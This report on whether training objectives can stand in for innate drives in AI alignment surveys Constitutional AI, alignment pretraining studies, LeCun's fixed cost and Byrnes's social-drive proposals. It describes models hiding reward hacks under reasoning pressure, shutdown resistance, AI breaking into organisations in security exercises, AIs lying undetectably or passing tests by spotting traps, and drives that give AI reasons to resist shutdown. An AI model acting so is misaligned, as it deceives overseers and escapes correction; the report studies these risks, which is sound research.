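Byrnes thinks human rewards also depend on thoughts, which might suggest scoring a model's written reasoning as well as its answers. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes Google's October 2026 safety report on a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's reasoning. Over the run, the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

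### Training on written principles

Nobody can tell what a reward model rewards by looking at its weights. Developers can instead write down what they want and have the language model apply it. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, according to Fortune (2026). A model can also judge which of two answers better follows a principle, and these judgements can replace human ones in training a reward model.

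*Living constitutions* (2026) traces how Anthropic's principles have changed. The 2023 version had short rules for such comparisons, with wording like "please choose the response that is", and drew on sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The January 2026 version, written mainly by the philosopher Amanda Askell, addresses Claude directly and argues for each value. Anthropic told Fortune that it wants models to "generalize and apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules".

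This method avoids information inaccessibility, Turner's argument that the genome can't directly specify most learned concepts. Developers write the word "honest" after pretraining, when the model has already learned roughly what people mean by it. They don't need to know which connections encode honesty, because reading the word activates the model's concept. Turner's engineer, who wanted an AI that cares about trees, could now write "trees". So even if Turner is right about the genome, AI developers might still be able to specify these concepts through language, which evolution couldn't use.

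But a model can apply a concept without caring about it, just as Byrnes's high-functioning sociopaths can say which action is honourable. The model changes through training towards the answers it has approved, and it can learn to produce answers that merely look principled to the judge. The judge may also share the faults of the model it is judging. If a model's idea of honesty allows flattering omissions, it will probably accept them when it criticises its own answers.

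The move from rules to reasons has some experimental support. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned small models, with about 4 billion parameters, to show a behaviour in one setting and looked for it in others. The behaviours were concern for animals, resistance to being shut down, and putting the final answer in a box, which the models learned on maths problems. The researchers concluded that a behaviour transfers better when the training includes the reason for it. Reasons could therefore help to spread a bad trait, such as shutdown resistance, as well as a good one.

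Two models can follow the same rule for different reasons, which would matter in a situation that the rule doesn't cover. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers wrote instructions for sorting a model's private reasoning by whether it appealed to the constitution, to some other policy or to no rules at all. When the reasoning cited the constitution, the sorter also had to record whether the model obeyed the rule for its own sake or because the rule served some further value. This check works only if the reasoning accurately reflects how the model decides.

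Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always live up to the document. That behaviour can fall far short, as it did when Claude models broke into real organisations during security exercises.

### Shaping values during pretraining

Developers usually apply a reward model or a constitution after a language model has trained on most of its text. Some of that text is about AI, and much of the text about AI, from science fiction to safety research, describes systems that lie or seize power. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on such descriptions makes a model more likely to behave that way when someone tells it that it is an AI.

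Researchers pretrained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one on ordinary text and another on the same text after a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the data. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and behaved badly for one version and well for the other. These documents included news articles, textbook chapters and film plots, and explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

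The researchers then asked the models 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, an AI has to design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, but not those in the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer before any further training.

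| What the model read | Questions with related documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would produce the misaligned answer half the time, so the model trained on ordinary text had only a slight preference for good behaviour. The 9% might partly reflect memorization of similar stories, but memorization can't easily explain the 6%. Adding good examples also worked much better than removing bad ones. One possible reason is that a model trained on no examples of an AI in a difficult position learns nothing about how to handle one.

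The effect persisted after further training. After the researchers fine-tuned all four models on the same conversations and preferences, and instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AI chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one that had read ordinary text. The drawback was a drop of 2 to 4 percentage points in average performance on tests of general ability.

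Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tried to teach the values more directly. They had another model insert a short first-person comment into about a tenth of the pretraining documents, including all those that a classifier had rated harmful, evaluating the preceding text by a constitution. The same special marker came before each comment and, later, before the assistant's replies to users. The model being trained thus learned about the world from the documents and about the assistant's view of it from the comments.

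The team compared models trained on the comments throughout pretraining with models that saw them only at the end. On unfamiliar dilemmas, such as whether to report faked results in the trial of a life-saving drug, the early models chose risky actions less often than the late ones. The gap was about 4 percentage points for models with 1.7 billion parameters and 19 points for models with 3 billion parameters that were trained on five times as much text. The early models also ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the others ranked learning and creativity highest.

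Tice and colleagues found much less benefit from starting early. Their documents about well-behaved AI reduced misaligned answers to 13.2% when the model read them throughout pretraining and to 15.2% when it read them only in the last 1%. The two experiments used different kinds of text and different tests. A model may easily absorb documents about how AI systems behave late in pretraining, but need longer to form a habit of judging everything it reads. Neither team repeated its pretraining with different random seeds, so chance could also explain some of the disagreement.

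The best time to introduce safety material during pretraining probably depends on the aim. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, gave models only safe text at first, then added harmful material rewritten to explain the danger, along with examples of refusing harmful requests. With ordinary text generation, models that received this material after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest right after pretraining, and models trained only on safe text were the least safe. Adding the material from the beginning worked best when the researchers used a generation method that steers the model away from text it recognises as harmful. Starting then also made harmful and safe examples easier to tell apart in the model's internal activity.

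### A comparison with evolved priors

Tice and colleagues call the tendencies a model has after pretraining its "alignment prior". Like an evolved prior, these tendencies exist before learning from reward begins and are not themselves a reward.

The clearest sign of an evolved prior is that learners with different predispositions learn different things from the same experience. After illness, Garcia and Koelling's rats learned to avoid a flavour but not a light. Minder and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned some models on ordinary conversations and others on conversations in the style of the inserted comments. The second kind reduced risky choices more in models trained on the comments from the start than in models never trained on them.

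The model that had read about AI behaving badly was at first slightly worse behaved than the ordinary one but, unexpectedly, better behaved after the same fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to find and remove in later training.

In other respects the inserted texts resemble culture more than instinct. A newborn's preference for three dark dots contains almost no information about people, so the baby has to learn the rest from experience. The synthetic documents supply the content itself, much as a family's stories teach a child how someone like her is supposed to behave. This is closer to Millidge's account of values as learned concepts. It also means that nothing protects what the model learned from the texts, since later training adjusts the same connections that hold it, whereas a genome rebuilds its priors in every child.

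### Lasting values or surface behaviour

Whether these objectives can replace innate reward depends mainly on how well their effects survive later training. Minder and colleagues provide the best evidence that values can last. When they disabled the internal signal that makes a model refuse harmful requests, refusals broke down in every version, but the models trained on the comments from the start still followed the constitution better than the others. They also removed every example that cited a particular article of the constitution from the later fine-tuning. Ordinary models then never cited the article. The models trained on the comments from the start cited it about a fifth as often as they did after full fine-tuning, so they were using something they had learned only in pretraining.

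Training objectives don't act throughout a model's learning, but developers can also make up for this by mixing old safety examples into later training. When Minder and colleagues trained finished models further on 60,000 chemistry examples, all of them became less aligned, and the success rate of one simple kind of attack rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 of the old safety examples brought the rate back to about 2% and restored the models' values. If developers keep including such examples as a model learns, the examples could do part of what hunger and social contact do for a person.

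The opposing view is that developers mostly change how a model sounds. Sam and colleagues argue that methods applied after pretraining reshape surface behaviour, citing studies in which the effect often reached only the first few word fragments of an answer and others in which harmless fine-tuning undid it. Minder and colleagues go further, concluding that later training can't install values a model did not learn in pretraining. That is a strong claim to base on models far smaller than commercial ones, and it fits poorly with their own results, because even the early models needed matching later training before their values showed in the dilemmas.

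Pretraining may not shape a model's values deeply enough either. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) examines emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave worse in general. Researchers trained a large open model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good values because it helps developers find flaws in their tests. They hoped this would keep a model that later learned to cheat from becoming bad in other ways, but it did not. Tice and colleagues also found that their pretraining did not prevent emergent misalignment.

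Both pretraining experiments mainly measured which of a few listed answers a model rated most likely, so a model could pass just by having learned what a good AI is supposed to choose. Byrnes would expect a learner without social drives to learn this too, but to ignore it once something else brought more reward.

Neither team put its models through long reinforcement learning on tasks, where other behavior often earns more reward. Minder and colleagues note that companies now use about as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and they cite work by researchers at OpenAI as evidence that it can erode alignment. They don't know whether the values they instilled would survive it. An experiment could test this by taking two models that saw the same comments, one early in training and one late, giving both long reinforcement learning on tasks whose checks they could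 cheat, and comparing how often they cheat and how far the cheating spreads. Models with 3 billion parameters are too weak for most such tasks, so the experiment would need a much larger and more expensive pretraining run.

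## Whether a built-in reward module can stand in

Later training can erode the values a language model learned from text. A rat's appetite for salt is better protected because innate circuits produce it. Some researchers want to give AI systems similar protection with a separate reward-generating module that learning can't alter.

### LeCun's fixed cost

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun sketched a machine whose motives all come from inside it. It would learn about the world mostly by watching, make plans, and act to keep a quantity called energy low. Energy measures discomfort, so it works like reward with the sign reversed.

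| Part | What it does | Does it learn? |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts what would follow from a series of actions | Yes |
| Actor | Proposes actions | Yes |
| Intrinsic cost | Scores how uncomfortable a situation is | No |
| Critic | Predicts the intrinsic cost to come | Yes |

To fetch a tray, the actor proposes a series of movements, the world model predicts the situation after each one, and the intrinsic cost and the critic score every predicted situation. The actor then adjusts the movements to lower the total score, and repeats this until the total is low enough. The system carries out only the first movement or two, then observes the world again and makes a new plan. Because this planning is slow, a faster network learns to imitate the planner's choices, much as a practised skill becomes a habit.

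The score for each situation is a weighted sum:

cost = (u₁ × IC₁ + u₂ × IC₂ + …) + (v₁ × TC₁ + v₂ × TC₂ + …)

Each IC is a fixed drive, each TC is a learned prediction from the critic, and the weights u and v set how much each counts. For a robot, LeCun suggests drives that respond to strain on its joints, dangerous heat or a low battery. He also mentions curiosity and social drives, such as enjoying human company and praise and finding people's pain unpleasant. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds a cost for breaking hard-coded rules of behaviour.

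The machine stores each situation in memory with its intrinsic cost, and the critic learns from these records by reducing the squared difference between the cost it predicted and the cost that came later. If a robot overheats in a boiler room, its critic will learn to predict a high cost in the corridor outside, by the same process that makes a bakery attractive to a child who gets sugar there.

LeCun insists that neither learning nor outside interference may change the intrinsic cost, because he wants to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". But the configurator, another module, sets the weights on the drives that make up this cost, so that the agent can concentrate on different goals at different times. Suppose a robot can take a short route that involves shoving someone, at a cost of 0.2 in battery and 1.0 in human pain, or a long route that costs 0.6 in battery. With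 both weights at 1, the short route costs 1.2 and the robot takes the long one. If the configurator lowers the weight on human pain to 0.2, the short route costs 0.4 and the robot shoves the person, even though its drives are the same.

A fixed drive also needs a way to detect what it should respond to. The intrinsic cost gets its description of the world from modules that learn, so a rule that detected human pain in the first month might detect something else a year later. This is Turner's information inaccessibility problem in a machine. A battery gauge avoids it because engineers know where the gauge's wire goes, just as the genome can rely on the position of the retina's output cells.

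### What to write in the fixed cost

Byrnes accepts much of this design, which resembles his picture of the brain. In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he objects that nobody knows what code to put in the intrinsic cost, and that several of the suggested drives would make a capable AI harder to control. An AI that dislikes a low battery and realizes people might not recharge it has a reason to charm them or find a power supply it can use without permission. Drives to avoid pain and satisfy curiosity give it similar reasons, since people might hurt it or give it nothing interesting to do.

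Byrnes thinks removing those three drives wouldn't help much. An AI may need curiosity to learn at all, and even a wish to design a better solar cell gives it a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. He also doesn't expect treating the AI well to be enough, because sociopaths feel hunger, pain and curiosity too, and treating them kindly doesn't reliably make them kind.

The 2022 paper describes the remaining drives, the social ones, in a few phrases. Byrnes guessed how an engineer would implement them. People would watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether nearby humans feel joy, whether the robot is in human company, whether someone is praising it, and whether anyone is in pain. A network would learn to predict a weighted average of the ratings, with pain weighted negatively.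 Engineers would then freeze the network and make it part of the intrinsic cost.

Suppose the robot straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin, and in their delirium they thank it again and again. This scene would earn top marks on the first four questions and the bottom mark for pain. The robot wouldn't necessarily pursue it, just as people who know that heroin feels good don't necessarily seek it out, but Byrnes sees no strong reason to expect that it wouldn't. The frozen network has to score scenes unlike any that people rated, and the critic has to judge plans unlike any that the robot has tried. The planner makes both problems worse because its search favors cases where a mistaken score looks attractive. For example, a robot that enjoyed films of happy people might discover that certain odd textures made the films far more enjoyable.

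Byrnes admits that LeCun may have meant something else, and every module in the 2022 paper is only a sketch, but he thinks motives deserve more care than the rest. He compares the paper to a plan for engineering a new intelligent species that treats whether the species will care about people as a detail. His argument is strongest against a network trained on a few thousand labelled scenes. Developers could now ask a language model whether the people in a scene are doing well, and it would probably not mistake drugged captives for happy friends. But the language model would then be a fixed reward model, and the planner would still search for whatever that model misjudged.

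Chen and Macosko think the deeper problem is that AI objectives have too few parts, and suggest that alignment may be a problem of "architectural under-specification". The chess program AlphaZero needs only +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, whereas an animal can fail in many ways, by starving, choking, overheating or losing its companions, and has signals for each. LeCun's formula allows any number of drives, but Byrnes's battery example shows that extra ones can add to the danger. Hunger, pain and curiosity often conflict in an animal, but each would give an AI a reason to want control over its circumstances, so adding drives helps only if some of them are about people.

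Chen and Macosko also give a reason to doubt that the drives should stay fixed. Caribou time their migration by day length, but the plants they eat grow according to temperature, so as the climate warms, the herds arrive at the wrong time. The steering subsystem can change the strength of its drives, as it does at puberty, but only evolution can add a new one. Engineers could rewrite an AI's module much faster than evolution could, though LeCun's ban on outside modification, taken literally, would stop them too.

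### Copying sympathy and approval

Human drives sometimes produce kind people, so the human brain is one place to look for the missing reward code. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes a hypothetical in which somebody builds an AI that learns as the brain does, finds that it pursues its reward ruthlessly, and asks Byrnes what reward function to write instead. He would not copy human nature wholesale, because human social instincts also produce bloodlust and status-seeking, and have only ever operated in human bodies and cultures, at human speed.

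| Drive | Byrnes's choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy Reward | Keep | The AI should want people to be happy |
| Approval Reward | Keep | Pride and respect for norms should restrain the pursuit of happiness |
| Schadenfreude Reward | Omit | Nobody needs an AI that enjoys suffering |
| Provocation Reward | Omit | Nobody needs an AI that picks fights |
| Play, loneliness, love, lust and the wish to be feared | Omit | He sees no use for them in making AI safe |

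In the formula reward ≈ f × a × p, engineers could remove both hostile drives by keeping f, the setting that runs from enemy to friend, above zero for everyone. Byrnes doesn't think an AI needs spite to stand up to bullies, because sympathy for their victims and some planning would be enough. He is less sure that an emotion can be left out altogether, because his proposed circuit detects another person's feelings by briefly evoking the same feeling in the observer, and the omission might disrupt this. He considers leaving in a trace of spite, perhaps only during training.

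Sympathy alone isn't enough, because an AI that cared only about how people felt would try to maximise pleasure, for example by putting everyone on heroin drips. It might replace humanity with matter arranged to feel as much bliss as possible. Byrnes would rather have a future of "fun, wonder, friendship, and baffling cosmopolitan diversity", and he expects nearly everyone to agree. Approval Reward is meant to prevent the AI from overriding what people want. An AI that took pride in respecting people's wishes wouldn't put them on heroin drips, because most people don't want that.

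Building the copy would take several steps:

1. **Find the AI's concepts of human emotions and label them**, so that the reward module can read them. The AI could form its concepts by watching a great many videos of people, and engineers could then search its network for them. Or it could have emotions of its own, and learn which concepts go with them as people are supposed to.
2. **Make the AI think about people's feelings** when it sees them, with detectors for faces and voices and a mild reward for paying attention to people.
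3. **Let it meet real people** who react to what it does. Videos can teach sympathy, but approval requires somebody who is thinking about the AI.

Byrnes leans towards searching the network to get the labels. He would also like a complete model of human emotions to guide the work, but doesn't expect to have one soon.

### How the copy could go wrong

An AI with a built-in reward module might care about the wrong beings. People's innate detectors for faces, voices and touch reliably lead them to sympathise with their families and not with bacteria, but whether they sympathise with flies and bees varies by culture and individual. An AI with the same machinery, including the human tendency to look away from suffering, could become as indifferent to us as most people are to bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes would tune the detectors to respond only to people, and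 trust the AI to treat animals well because people want it to. The AI's treatment of animals would then depend entirely on how much people cared about them.

Another worry is that good behaviour depends on the chance of getting caught. When Byrnes feels tempted to lie, he imagines someone finding out and feels ashamed. A far more capable AI could devise lies that nobody would ever detect, so it might never imagine being caught. If it simply wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into adoring it. Byrnes counters that some people try to live up to what Jesus or a cartoon character would think of them, and no one tries to brainwash a cartoon character. He also dreads being caught in lies that the other person wouldn't mind, yet hardly minds annoying people with an opinion he is sure of. He infers that he is protecting his image of himself as honest.

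Byrnes concludes that this kind of pride can survive a great imbalance of power, but only if it develops in the right way. The evidence for that is thin. Most of it is his own introspection, and he has never held such power. He mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who ran Singapore for three decades and in Byrnes's opinion stayed fairly sane and humble, but he also mentions the saying that absolute power corrupts absolutely.

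Desires about outcomes might also crowd out honesty and pride. An AI that wanted as much pleasure in the world as possible, and also wanted to respect social norms, could nudge the norms a little each year until they allowed what it wanted, without ever breaking one. Byrnes replies that an AI proud of its integrity would notice what it was doing to the culture and object. He adds that an extremely strong Sympathy Reward would overwhelm every other motive and an extremely weak one would do nothing, so a strength somewhere in between should work. But that doesn't guarantee a workable strength, because sympathy might start to make a useful difference only at a strength of 3 and already overwhelm the other motives at 2. He grants that the argument isn't conclusive and that nobody knows the right setting.

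Approval Reward by itself doesn't determine which virtues an AI takes pride in. Engineers could choose whose approval counts. If they chose a man called Hugh, every rewarded episode would involve his approval, but some wouldn't involve honesty. Byrnes expects that seeming honest to Hugh is easier to learn than being honest. He would rather start with a desire from which pride can develop. Someone who loves wine comes to admire other wine lovers and then takes pride in being one. Similarly, an AI that innately disliked confusion and delighted in understanding might come to take pride in working out the truth and sharing it.

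That is how Byrnes explains his own scruples about honesty, and he admits that familiarity is part of the appeal. He is still unsure how the mechanism works. It relies on one thought somehow spilling over into another, and he remarks that someone who knew nothing about people would never propose it. He would have such an AI advise people on defending themselves against dangerous AI, but not act on its own. He writes of this plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but the alternatives seem worse to him.

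### Whether the AI should go on learning what to value

Two dilemmas arise no matter how well engineers write the drives, one of which Byrnes calls the visceral reaction updating dilemma. Suppose a fixed detector produces a reward whenever a person nearby smiles, and learned predictors (thought assessors, in his theory) attach good feeling to whatever leads to smiles. Engineers can let the predictors keep learning from the detector or stop their learning at some point.

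If the predictors keep learning, the AI may one day invent a drug or a lifelike animated face that triggers the detector, and its values will shift toward that invention, as Goodhart's law predicts. If the predictors stop learning, the AI keeps the reactions it formed early on, when it knew people only as physical bodies, while its understanding of the world keeps growing. Once it has met software copies of people, or come to think of a person as a pattern of neural activity, those reactions may no longer clearly apply to anything. LeCun's machine keeps learning, since its critic never stops training on the fixed cost. Cannell's proxy matching, in which a learned concept replaces its detector, is closer to stopping.

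The value drift dilemma is about whether to fix the values themselves. If engineers lock in a value such as the wrongness of torture, they rule out moral growth and may build something that breaks when technology and understanding change. If they lock in nothing, no one can predict what the AI will want after years of learning.

For a long time, Byrnes would reject one plan because of one side of a dilemma, then reject its replacement because of the other. He now leans towards letting the predictors go on learning and locking in no values, mainly because human societies already live this way. He also thinks an AI could use foresight to protect the values it cares about. The comparison with human societies is weaker than it looks, because each generation so far has been able to undo some of the last one's mistakes, whereas a single AI far more powerful than everybody else might leave no one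 able to do so.

His plan for an AI that only gives advice would postpone part of the problem, since the AI would meet fewer new technologies before it had thought about them. But even thinking hard about philosophy might disrupt its concepts.

### Searching for rewards as evolution did

No one wrote the human drives, which came from selection among many variants. Engineers could try the same thing and search for a reward function instead of designing one. David Ackley and Michael Littman did this in a simulation in 1991, which Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, describe. Simulated creatures moved about a grid that contained food, predators and hiding places. Each had two small neural networks. The evaluation network rated how good the creature's situation was, and its connections stayed fixed from birth. The action network chose the next move and learned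 throughout life from the change in the rating:

reward = rating of the present situation − rating of the previous one

A creature that moved from a situation it rated 0.3 to one it rated 0.7 received a reward of 0.4 and became more likely to make that move again. Its genome set the whole evaluation network and the starting connections of the action network. Creatures with enough energy reproduced, with mutations, and those that starved or met a predator died. The experimenters never scored the creatures, so selection depended only on which ones survived to reproduce.

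Ackley and Littman measured how long populations lasted before they died out. Populations that could both evolve and learn lasted longest, and those that could only evolve did far worse. Those that could only learn came a close second, so evolved goals added only a little by this measure. In early generations, the genes that made nearness to food feel good hardly varied, because creatures needed this reward to learn to approach food. Later, an inborn tendency to approach food replaced this primary reward, and the genes for the reward began to vary.

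### Why the best reward differs from the goal

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, made the search for a good reward function exact enough to show what one looks like. They defined the best reward function as the r that maximises average fitness over a range of environments. Their agent lived on a six-by-six grid, and walls with gaps in them divided the grid into four rooms. Food was always available in one corner and water in another, but the corners changed from one agent's life to the next.

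Eating removed the agent's hunger for one time step, and each step without hunger added 1 to its fitness. Drinking didn't add to fitness directly, but the agent couldn't eat while thirsty, and after a drink thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The agent learned by a form of temporal difference learning over a life of 75,000 steps.

Each reward function was just four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 of them and recorded the average fitness agents achieved with each.

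| The agent's state | Fitness gained | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The best reward function penalized thirst, although thirst is not part of the definition of fitness. A hungry agent received −0.05 per step if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it was not, a difference of 0.04.

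If the agent's reward simply followed fitness, a hungry agent that drank would get the same reward as one that wandered, so the reward would not show that drinking was useful. To learn that, the agent would have to drink, happen to reach the food before thirst returned, eat, and repeat this until the value of eating had spread back, step by step, to drinking. Even when food and water are in neighbouring corners, the walk takes at least five moves, and the chance of not being thirsty after five steps is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. For opposite corners, the walk takes at least ten moves, and the chance falls to about 35%.

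With the thirst penalty, the first drink is rewarded at once, so the agent learns to value water before it has ever eaten. The size of the penalty also matters. Relief from thirst lasts about ten steps on average, so with a penalty of 0.04 a drink is worth roughly 10 × 0.04 = 0.4, ignoring the discount on later rewards. A meal raises the reward from −0.01 to 0.5 for one step, a gain of 0.51. The agent therefore has reason to seek water but not to stay near it. With a penalty of 0.4, a drink would be worth about 4, or nearly eight meals, and the agent would have good reason to linger by the water. Singh and colleagues found reward functions that kept agents free of thirst much more of the time, but those agents ate too seldom to do well. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and every reward function that outperformed the best strictly fitness-based one penalized thirst to some degree.

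A second experiment produced something like play. Agents could open boxes, which contained food only during the second half of the agents' lives. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalized a half-open box slightly less than a closed one. Agents with that reward spent their first 10,000 steps opening boxes for no benefit, so they already knew how when the food appeared. Agents whose reward followed fitness had to start learning to open boxes then.

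An agent with unlimited time would probably find water without a built-in reward to guide it. Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that designers should choose an agent's rewards separately from their own goals, because good rewards can make up for the agent's limits. This complicates any plan to copy human drives. If evolution tuned those drives to make up for the limits of human brains and lifetimes, a learner with different limits might need different rewards to end up with the same values.

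### Why a search needs a score

The early searches tried thousands of candidate reward functions one after another. Barto (2010) describes a more direct method, which calculates how a small change in the reward function would affect fitness, then adjusts the function to increase fitness. Starting from random rewards, the method found good ones for both the hungry-thirsty grid and the boxes. More recently, language models have done part of this work. In the 2025 experiment, one model wrote reward functions and learned from how well other agents performed with them.

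Researchers have also searched for better starting points instead of better rewards. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, briefly trained each network in a population, selected those that had learned best, and bred the next generation from the connections their parents had before training. In this report's terms, they evolved a prior. On a task that required matching items to their attributes, the training a network needed fell from 1,597 rounds to 148 after 4,000 generations. The journal's editors called the evidence incomplete. On another task, balancing a pole, the evolved networks did no better than untrained ones, although their moves agreed with those of successfully trained networks more often than chance.

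All of these searches except Ackley and Littman's compare reward functions using a number that somebody can calculate, such as steps without hunger, correct answers or rounds of training. Kindness and honesty have no such number. In the definition of the best reward, F(h) scores a whole life history, and nobody can write down an F that gives a high score to every good life and a low one to every life that only looks good.

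If human judges supplied the score, the search would favour reward functions that produce agents the judges like, including agents that lie without being caught. Developers could improve the measure by setting traps, such as a task with a tempting way to cheat and a hidden check. This might work well for narrow faults that they know how to detect, and would be worth trying for those. But passing would show only that an agent didn't cheat in traps of that kind, and some agents might pass because they had learned to recognise a trap.

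Ackley and Littman's method needs no score because it lets creatures live or die. However, it selects for survival, and an AI that is good at surviving will not necessarily treat people well. Human compassion probably evolved because it helped our ancestors among companions of roughly equal strength. Repeating that history with artificial agents would, at best, select for agents that treat one another well.

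Even in the future Byrnes imagines, where training a capable system takes so little computing power that engineers could try one reward function after another, they would still have to decide which resulting agent was good. The definition also averages fitness over the environments an agent might be born into. The environment that matters most is one in which the AI is far more powerful than anyone who might correct it, and engineers can't sample that environment in advance.

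People probably differ in the inherited strength of their drives, and some grow up to care more about the truth than about being liked. Byrnes plans to compare personality research with his theory, hoping to work out which settings of these drives tend to produce such people. That would give engineers a starting point. But the score would still come from people's judgements of one another, and hardly any of the people in those studies will have held much power.
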